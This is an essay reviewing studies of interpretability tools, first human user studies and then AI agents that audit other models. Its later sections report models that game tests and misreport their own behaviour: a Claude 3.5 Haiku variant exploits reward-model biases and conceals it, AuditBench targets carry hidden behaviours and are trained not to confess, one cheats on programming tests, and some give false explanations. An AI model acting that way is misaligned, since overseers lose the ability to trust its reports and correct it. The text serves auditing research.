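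One participant with the updating display ignored it, saying that the replies themselves showed whether the chatbot was honest or toxic. This person called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38, so the rating counts as a large error in the study. Yet the replies did read as supportive. The chatbot may have had an unempathetic disposition that did not show in its words, or the score may have been wrong about this conversation.

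The researchers had checked their scores against system prompts written to express each trait at a set strength, and the scores closely matched those strengths. They had also found that messages designed to provoke a trait moved its score in the right direction, though for sycophancy in the standard assistant the shift was tiny (0.06). To settle cases like this one, independent raters would have to judge the replies that participants read.

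### A dashboard of the user

A language model's activations also encode guesses about the user. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, which shows these guesses in a panel beside the chat window. The panel lists the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage. All four start as "unknown" and update during the conversation.

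The estimates come from linear probes, simple classifiers that each learn one direction in the residual stream of LLaMa2Chat-13B. The probes were trained on conversations in which language models played different kinds of users. The best probes were right 94 to 98% of the time on conversations held back from training. Real users may be harder to classify, because a model that plays an older adult is likely to rely on stereotypes.

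Users can also change the estimate. If they pin "male" at 100%, the software adds a vector for that attribute to the model's activations and generates the answer again. Chen and colleagues tested this with 30 questions per attribute whose answers might depend on the user. GPT-4 compared the answers from opposite settings and matched them to the right settings 93 to 100% of the time. In one troubling case, the chatbot was asked about travel to Hawaii and at first offered both direct and connecting flights, but it stated that there were no direct flights when the user's status was set to low.

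The nineteen people who tried the dashboard appreciated seeing the model's internal state. Chen and colleagues report that it helped participants expose biased behaviour and increased their sense of control. Sixteen of them were students or researchers, and most had a background in science or technology, so it is unclear how other people would react to seeing a machine estimate their social class. The experiment with GPT-4 gives the sense of control some objective support, because the pins do change the answers. Neural Transparency's display has no such control, so its users can act on what they see only by rewriting the prompt.

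### People with technical training

Few studies of technically trained users measure whether technical knowledge makes these tools easier to use, as one would expect it to. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for finding the sparse autoencoder features that represent a chosen concept. Its six linked views let a user refine a search term, pick a layer, explore a map of features, examine one feature, test it on new text and steer the model with it.

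One view plots example texts by how strongly they activate a feature and how closely they match its label. Texts that score high on one measure and low on the other suggest that the label is wrong or incomplete. In a demonstration, a feature labelled as referring to plants activated strongly on a text where "plant" meant a factory. The plot is a sensible way to reveal a problem that readers might miss in a list of top examples.

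Twelve computer science students with some experience in language model research used ConceptViz for about 40 minutes after a training session. They first looked for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and then explored a concept of their choice. Average ratings for the ten questionnaire items ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5, which suggests that the students found the tool pleasant and plausible. Li and colleagues didn't compare it with another tool or report whether participants found the right feature, so it is unclear whether ConceptViz helped them reach correct conclusions.

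Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), observed eleven data scientists as they examined a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Some used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each input, so each effect can be plotted on its own. Others used SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Both offer charts that people could easily over-interpret, though neither displays a network's hidden layers.

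The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a suspicious spike at that age. The table shows how many participants identified each issue:

| Issue | Found by |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 might not suit current conditions | 10 of 11 |
| Ways to improve the model, based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |
| Missing ages filled in with 38 | 4 of 11 |
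| The same information about education included twice | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |

Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, although all had received a tutorial. Some trusted the tools partly because they were publicly available. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, respondents leaned towards deploying a model even when the researchers had altered its explanations to make no sense, though more experienced respondents did this less. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several other studies in which practitioners and members of the public misused or over-trusted such tools.

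Experience doesn't always help. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) gave SHAP to twelve expert and eleven novice data scientists and asked them ten questions about a model and its explanations. Novices got 80.9% right and experts 74.2%, but the groups were so small and the scores so varied that this difference could easily be chance. The experts were also all 30 or younger, which limits how much experience they could have had. Both groups were about equally confident, at around 6 out of 7.

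Novices went through all the charts and used them to guide their exploration, which helped them remember details but risked over-reliance. Experts began with a hypothesis and consulted only the relevant charts. They were more critical, but also more rigid. A viewer that opens with a tour of the most active features would suit the novices' approach, while one that opens with a search box would suit the experts'.

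Evidence about working interpretability researchers is even scarcer. The best comes from the labelling experiment by Kim and colleagues. It included only three such researchers, but it had reference answers, so it could show where they went wrong.

### What the ratings measure

The studies look less contradictory when their results are sorted by what each one measured:

| Tool | People | Liking or usability | Confidence or trust | Performance |
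|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchLens | 61 beginners | 59.1 of 100 | Self-rated understanding slightly higher than comparison group's | 7.44 of 13 correct, against 8.66 |
| Neural Transparency | 80 online participants | Helpfulness 5.98 of 7 | Trust 5.60 of 7, against 5.13 | No change in prompts or chatbots |
| Updating sunburst | 246 online participants | About as usable as fixed version, but less clear | No rise in confidence, unlike control group | Moderately smaller error, measured against displayed scores |
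| TalkTuner | 19, mostly technical | Positive | Greater sense of control | Users' own accounts of exposing bias |
| ConceptViz | 12 computer science students | 4.33 to 4.67 of 5 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Additive model or SHAP (2020) | 11 data scientists | Not reported | Over-trust | Between 1 and 10 people found each issue |
| SHAP (2026) | 23 data scientists | Not reported | About 6 of 7 | 80.9% for novices, 74.2% for experts |

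The most popular tools have weaker evidence that they help users than some less popular ones. People were enthusiastic about Neural Transparency, but it made no measurable difference to the chatbots they built. ConceptViz has uniformly high ratings but no performance data.

Satisfaction ratings are weak evidence of understanding. People can judge whether a chart was clear and pleasant to use, but they usually can't judge whether they interpreted it correctly, because they don't know the right answer. Someone who consistently misreads a chart gets no signal that anything is wrong. Participants who rate a tool have also often just received a friendly demonstration from the team that built it, which probably raises their ratings.

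Self-ratings contain some information. In both groups of the PatchLens trial, people who rated their understanding higher also tended to answer more questions correctly (correlations of 0.44 and 0.52), but the ratings did not work for comparing the two tools. Self-ratings were less useful in Naqvi and colleagues' first round of recruitment, which they discarded after finding that many applicants knew much less than they claimed. Almost everyone had rated their AI literacy highly, so the scale could not separate experts from novices.

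Liking also matters because people ignore displays they don't find useful. The participant who dismissed the updating sunburst got no benefit from it, however accurate it may have been. Satisfaction is therefore worth measuring as a condition for use. To measure understanding, researchers can plant a known fault in a model, as the 2020 study did, and count how many people find it with and without the tool.

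### Showing detail in stages

Users complained about crowding in both the PatchLens pilot and the main trial. A common remedy is progressive disclosure, which shows a simple view first and reveals more when the user asks for it. Huang and colleagues recommend it as a general principle for tools that expose a model's internals. TalkTuner displays only the most likely value for each attribute and keeps the alternatives in a drop-down list. The sunburst shows definitions and percentages only on hover. PatchLens gives hints in stages, first indicating where to look, then suggesting particular cells or prompts, and finally loading a working example.

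*Interpretative Interfaces* (Benabdallah, 2026) proposes a related design in which users would follow a single token through the layers and annotate what they notice, much as medieval readers wrote in the margins of manuscripts. They would see the model through "partial windows" instead of a complete display. Benabdallah argues that people learn more by handling a model's internals than by receiving an explanation. The design has not yet been tested with users. In the PatchLens trial, people who could intervene on a model experimented more, which gives the argument some support, but the trial has so far produced no evidence that they learned more.

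None of these studies compared a staged version of a tool with one that showed everything, so the case for staging rests mostly on common sense and users' complaints. Staging also hides information from the many people who will never open the second stage. A TalkTuner user who sees only "college education, 55%" may not realise that the model assigns another education level nearly the same probability. A designer should keep anything that could reverse the user's conclusion in the first view and put only supporting detail behind a click.

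Different users may also want to start from different views. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports on ten machine-learning practitioners who tried an explanation tool with several modes. Participants often used all the modes and asked to switch freely between them, although the researchers had hoped to learn which one people preferred. Most completed their tasks despite struggling with background concepts such as prior probabilities, and the paper argues that even experienced users need a well-designed tutorial.

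Staging can also make people think before they see an answer. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that such interventions can reduce over-reliance, whereas explanations alone often have little effect. Participants in the first sunburst study similarly had to predict each trait before the display appeared, but they didn't revise their prompts more than the control group. An interface could also place each prediction next to the score to make large gaps easy to see.

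### Putting caveats beside results

A tutorial is a poor place for warnings, because users have often forgotten them by the time they need them. Several people in the PatchLens pilot had heard an introductory talk on the logit lens and patching but could no longer tell the two apart. Lincroft and colleagues concluded that an explanation of what a result does and doesn't show has to appear alongside the result. They put notes on the limits of the logit lens next to its readouts and linked to explanations from each view.

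The tool's general notes were not enough to keep people's self-ratings in line with their scores, and the team says the tool only partly meets its own standard. General notes may be easy to skip, so a caveat tied to the particular result would probably work better. For example, after the Eiffel Tower patch, the interface could state that patching this one vector was enough to change the answer for these two prompts, and that the model may also store information about the landmark elsewhere.

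Such notes matter even more for failed experiments. If a patch leaves the output unchanged, a researcher learns that the relevant information is probably somewhere else. A beginner can't tell whether that is the reason, or whether the prompt was badly chosen or the tool is broken. Two people in the pilot lost confidence in PatchLens because of misleading output caused by a bug in how it handled spaces at the end of a prompt.

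A caveat can simply state when a display was calculated. One participant in the 2026 sunburst study based the final ratings partly on a fixed display that the software had calculated before the conversation began. This person rated the chatbot mildly sycophantic, although it had scored strongly towards honesty on ten of thirteen turns. The mistake might have been prevented by the label "based on the system prompt only" above the chart, or by fading the chart as the conversation went on.

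## Interfaces for AI agents that investigate models

Researchers now also give interpretability tools to AI agents, which are language models that run tools in a loop to investigate another model. An agent reads text and structured data, so colour and layout matter little to it. A person using PatchLens can take in a grid of tokens at a glance but will rarely look at more than a few dozen prompts. An agent can look up thousands of units, but everything it reads takes up space in its context, the amount of text it can work with at once.

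Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, had an agent explain the attention heads and other components of six circuits that earlier researchers had analysed. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, wrote its own prompts and used the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns. It made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component analysis. The same model did about as well when the researchers gave it a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in one pass, so more tool calls don't guarantee better explanations.

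Some tools quickly fill an agent's context. A verbalizer's descriptions of 32 activations can take up 16,000 tokens, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, limited each call to 32 token positions. Their sparse autoencoder tool returned the labels of the 15 most active features at each position, so a call covering 32 positions still returned 480 labels.

### An audit with different sets of tools

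Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared tools on the misaligned version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploits known biases in reward models and conceals that it does so. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no knowledge of the paper that introduced the target model. Across runs, the agent had different combinations of four tools: conversation with the target, sparse autoencoder features, text descriptions from a verbalizer, and search through the target's training data.

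The agent had to find the root cause of the misalignment and list as many resulting behaviours as it could. The main measure was the share of runs in which the agent found the root cause. A report counted as a success if it established that the target knew of reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, for example by naming the invented Oxford study. Finding only a behaviour, such as putting chocolate in recipes, was not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had tuned on 22 reports they graded by hand.

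Without access to training data, agents with text descriptions succeeded in 12 to 15% of runs, Anthropic reports. Agents without them succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The benefit of descriptions depended on what else the agent could search:

| Training data available for search | Effect of text descriptions | Effect of autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12–15% success, against under 3% | No reliable gain |
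| Pretraining text only | No benefit, because search alone did well | No reliable gain |
| All training data | Higher success rate | No reliable gain |

The pretraining text contained the documents about the Oxford study. Agents that could search only this text often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, even though it included the same documents. They seemed to expect misalignment to come from the later stages of training, and mostly searched there. A search tool that returned results from every stage for each query might have prevented this.

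Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute the difference between descriptions and features to what each tool could have learned. They trained both tools at the same layer, on generic text that did not include the Oxford documents. The autoencoder had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them. In an earlier experiment, agents had succeeded with an autoencoder trained on text that included the documents and failed with one trained on text without them. An autoencoder may therefore work partly as a way to search its own training data.

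The verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think training the verbalizer drew out this knowledge. In a typical successful run, the agent got the target to show one of its odd behaviours, read descriptions across the response, and found some that mentioned known reward-model biases.

So the verbalizer may have been recalling the study instead of reading it from the activations. The verbalizers for a later layer are some evidence against this, since they presumably began with the same knowledge but never mentioned the connecting idea. The source may not matter much to an auditor as long as the motive is real.

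The descriptions did not significantly increase the number of behaviours that agents found, and most audits that used them still failed to find the root cause. The rubric may also have helped a little. The researchers had added a clause giving credit for evidence from a model's internals, because an earlier version undervalued reports that used it. Anthropic calls the target a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

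### AuditBench

Testing on one target model gives little evidence for choosing tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained each behaviour into some models with documents describing it and into others with example conversations. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

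An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations. It could always chat with the model, and most configurations added one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Letting the target continue raw text, with an assistant model writing many varied openings | 58.0% |
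| Having the target write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Tools that did use internals helped most with the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. These tools raised the average success rate on those targets from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training. The logit lens and autoencoder features helped little with any type of target.

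Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can reveal relevant evidence without helping the agent that uses it. They suggest that the gap arises partly because agents often neglect useful tools and because noisy tools can distract them. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion without help, agents never tried it. Honesty steering made targets claim misalignment they didn't have, and agents followed these false leads.

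Agents also struggled to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. One of its features was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating.

Even these results required a lot of filtering, because Sheshadri and colleagues found the unfiltered output too long and noisy for agents to use. The autoencoder tool ran 50 prompts and took the 50 strongest features at each token. A language model then removed features for low-level patterns such as syntax, along with positions where the features had no common theme. The filtered features clearly helped in one case, raising the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16 for a target that criticised AI regulation. But activation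 oracles succeeded in 14 runs, and two of the assisted prompting tools in 15.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a better investigator might learn more from the same evidence. Karvonen and colleagues tested stronger agents on behaviour that arose without special training. Their pipeline, CHIVE, looks for odd responses to prompts that mostly come from real users, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the range of values returned by the function call randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, instead of 2 to 11, in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30.

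In one test of interpretability tools, Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs, it could make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a verbalizer or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools helped on 1,294 such questions about Gemma. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on how many calls and token positions the agent could use, and all of the differences were within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with the tools, and an overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to improve the prompts and settings didn't help.

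A planted behaviour often shows up as something that doesn't belong, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt, whereas the cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually already in the prompt. The tools' output almost always mentioned both the behaviour and whatever the edit would change, but almost never that one led to the other. When an edit changed the behaviour, the verbalizer's output made the causal link explicit for only 0.6% of the questions.

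The experiment excluded steering and patching because an agent that could intervene would nearly be running the test whose outcome it was supposed to predict. The experiment's findings therefore apply only to tools that read activations.

*Pando*, by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, included tools that estimate influence. The researchers trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each version followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those pieces. An agent saw ten decisions and the output of one tool, then predicted other decisions. The table shows the agent's accuracy for models that were not trained to explain themselves.

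| Extra information | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.0% |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% |
| Autoencoder features | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% |

Gradients mostly reflected which pieces of information drove the decision, while the other readouts mostly reflected what the prompt contained. This fits the distinction between influence and activity, but circuit tracing also estimates influence and gave no benefit, so showing influence isn't enough by itself. A simple program that searched for rules consistent with the ten decisions reached 77.1% without using the model's internals, though it was given the form of the rules.

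When a model had learned to explain its rule honestly, asking it was the most accurate method, at 81.8%. When it had learned to give a false explanation, asking lowered accuracy to 73.1%, while relevance patching still reached 78.7%. Interpretability tools are therefore most useful to an agent when the model's explanation is missing or untrustworthy.

### Records that an agent can search

Agents are already good at finding units for a given concept, but less good at using them to steer a model. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), the best agent scored 92.9 for finding autoencoder features that respond selectively to a concept, against 98.9 for an expert baseline. For steering a model with features, the best agent scored 31.5, against 57.8 for the baseline.

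The results of past analyses are harder to search, because they are often scattered across notebooks and scripts. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose storing them in a standard form called a Manifestation Unit. Each component of a network gets one record, which software fills in automatically:

| Field | Contents for a filter in an image classifier |
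|---|---|
| Entity | A unique name, such as "Filter Conv2.15" |
| Semantics | The classes it responds to, with strengths |
| Relations | Other filters that tend to be active with it or against it |
| Dynamics | Statistics such as its overall selectivity |
| Guidance | How much to amplify it in an experiment |

Records for attention heads have a sixth field for their attention patterns. If a question names a component, the software looks for an exact match, because search by meaning handles arbitrary names and numbers badly. For other questions, such as which filters detect dogs, it searches the remaining fields by meaning. A language model then answers from the retrieved records.

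Chouman and colleagues tested this with 50 questions about each of two small image networks. For the classifier, 96.8% of the top five results were relevant. A standard search method that combines keywords with meaning reached 20.4% with the same statistics, and searching records rewritten as prose reached 2.8%. Results for the image generator were similar. The margin may be smaller in practice, because software wrote the questions and 20 of each 50 were about a particular component, which is the kind of question exact matching handles best.

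The records could also be used to find filters that affected the classifier's behaviour. Amplifying eight filters retrieved for a class changed the prediction to that class in 76.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% for random filters. Switching off the eight filters for an image's correct class lowered accuracy by 38.3 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points for random filters.

Shorter records worked better on GPT-2. Chouman and colleagues searched for attention heads that earlier research had linked to a task, retrieving 30 of the model's 144 heads each time. The searches found 41% of the known heads on average when records contained only semantics and relations, and 20% when they contained all six fields, about what 30 random picks would find. The extra fields would be minor clutter for a person, but they changed which records the search returned. The protocol has not been tried on a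 large model, and it assigns one main concept to each component, which is a poor fit for components with several meanings.

*Retrieval is Enough* describes an agent that searches stored activations directly. It looks up examples, forms a hypothesis and tests it by building a linear probe. The method requires no training, and the agent did better than activation oracles and autoencoder-based agents at tasks such as finding concepts and revealing secrets.

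### Training a model to interpret models

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues for more training instead. Its proposal has three steps:

1. Choose a task that an assistant can do well only if it has learned something about a network's internals, such as predicting the result of an intervention.
2. Train an AI assistant on a very large number of examples of that task.
3. Make what the assistant has learned accessible to people, through its architecture or its training objective.

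The main example is the Predictive Concept Decoder. One part compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts that a person can inspect, and a second part answers questions about the model using only that list. The essay also suggests rewarding assistants for making claims that people can test, or for how well people do a task with the assistant's help.

The case for this approach is that it improves with more data and computing power, and that researchers can measure success on the training task. An assistant might also learn patterns too complicated for a person to find. One objection is that people who don't understand the first model would have to trust a second model they don't understand either.

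Activation oracles, which are trained similarly, show this is a practical problem. The four oracles in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) were right on 17 to 65% of samples, and one reported 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found many answers too vague to prove false. Many apparent successes came from paraphrasing text near the activation, so they revealed little about the model's deeper state.

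More training on the target doesn't necessarily help. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a secret word, and the oracles developed a blind spot for that word. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training in four ways, which made oracles easier to use but only marginally more capable.

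A bottleneck partly addresses the objection by limiting the information about the activations that reaches the second part of the assistant. But the first part could still select misleading concepts, and the second could fill gaps with general knowledge. Testing predictions is a stronger safeguard. If an assistant correctly predicts the effects of thousands of interventions, people have good reason to trust its next prediction of the same kind. They have less reason to trust its answer about whether a model secretly suspects it is being tested, because nobody can check that answer directly.

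### What an agent should pass on

A correct conclusion doesn't show that an agent did good research. Haklay and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised published findings about at least one of their circuits and could guess others from superficial cues. Some of the published answers were also unreliable. Earlier researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but in a test on 150 texts, that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. A grader comparing the agent's answer with the published one would have marked a more accurate description wrong.

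A person therefore needs evidence they can check without repeating the whole investigation. CHIVE's reports are a good example, because they list the suspected cause, the hypotheses that failed, and each edit to the prompt with the rate of the behaviour before and after. In the randomNum case, a reader can rename the parameters, sample 30 responses and count the mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues rely on these measured outcomes and don't treat the agent's written explanation as ground truth. A full investigation costs about one to two dollars in fees for the investigating model.

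Agents may need interpretability tools more for choosing between explanations than for coming up with them. Karvonen and colleagues told other Claude models about the Russian replies but not what caused them. Claude Opus 4.1 named the faulty training data among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six. The researchers knew the cause when they wrote the description, so they may have included hints. Still, a list of plausible causes is of limited use to a person if the agent hasn't tested them.

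An agent that cites a tool's output should include the layer, the token position and the original text or number. Chouman and colleagues' system fills its answers from stored records and checks the numbers it cites against those records. This check catches invented statistics but not mistakes in the records.

Some questions can't be tested with a clean experiment, such as whether a model's unstated suspicion of a test changed its behaviour. In that case, an agent could report how often descriptions mention a test for the prompt in question and for a comparable ordinary prompt. It should also say how many descriptions it read and include some that did not support its conclusion. If it read 500 descriptions and reported only the three that mention a test, the reader might mistake a few confabulations for a pattern.
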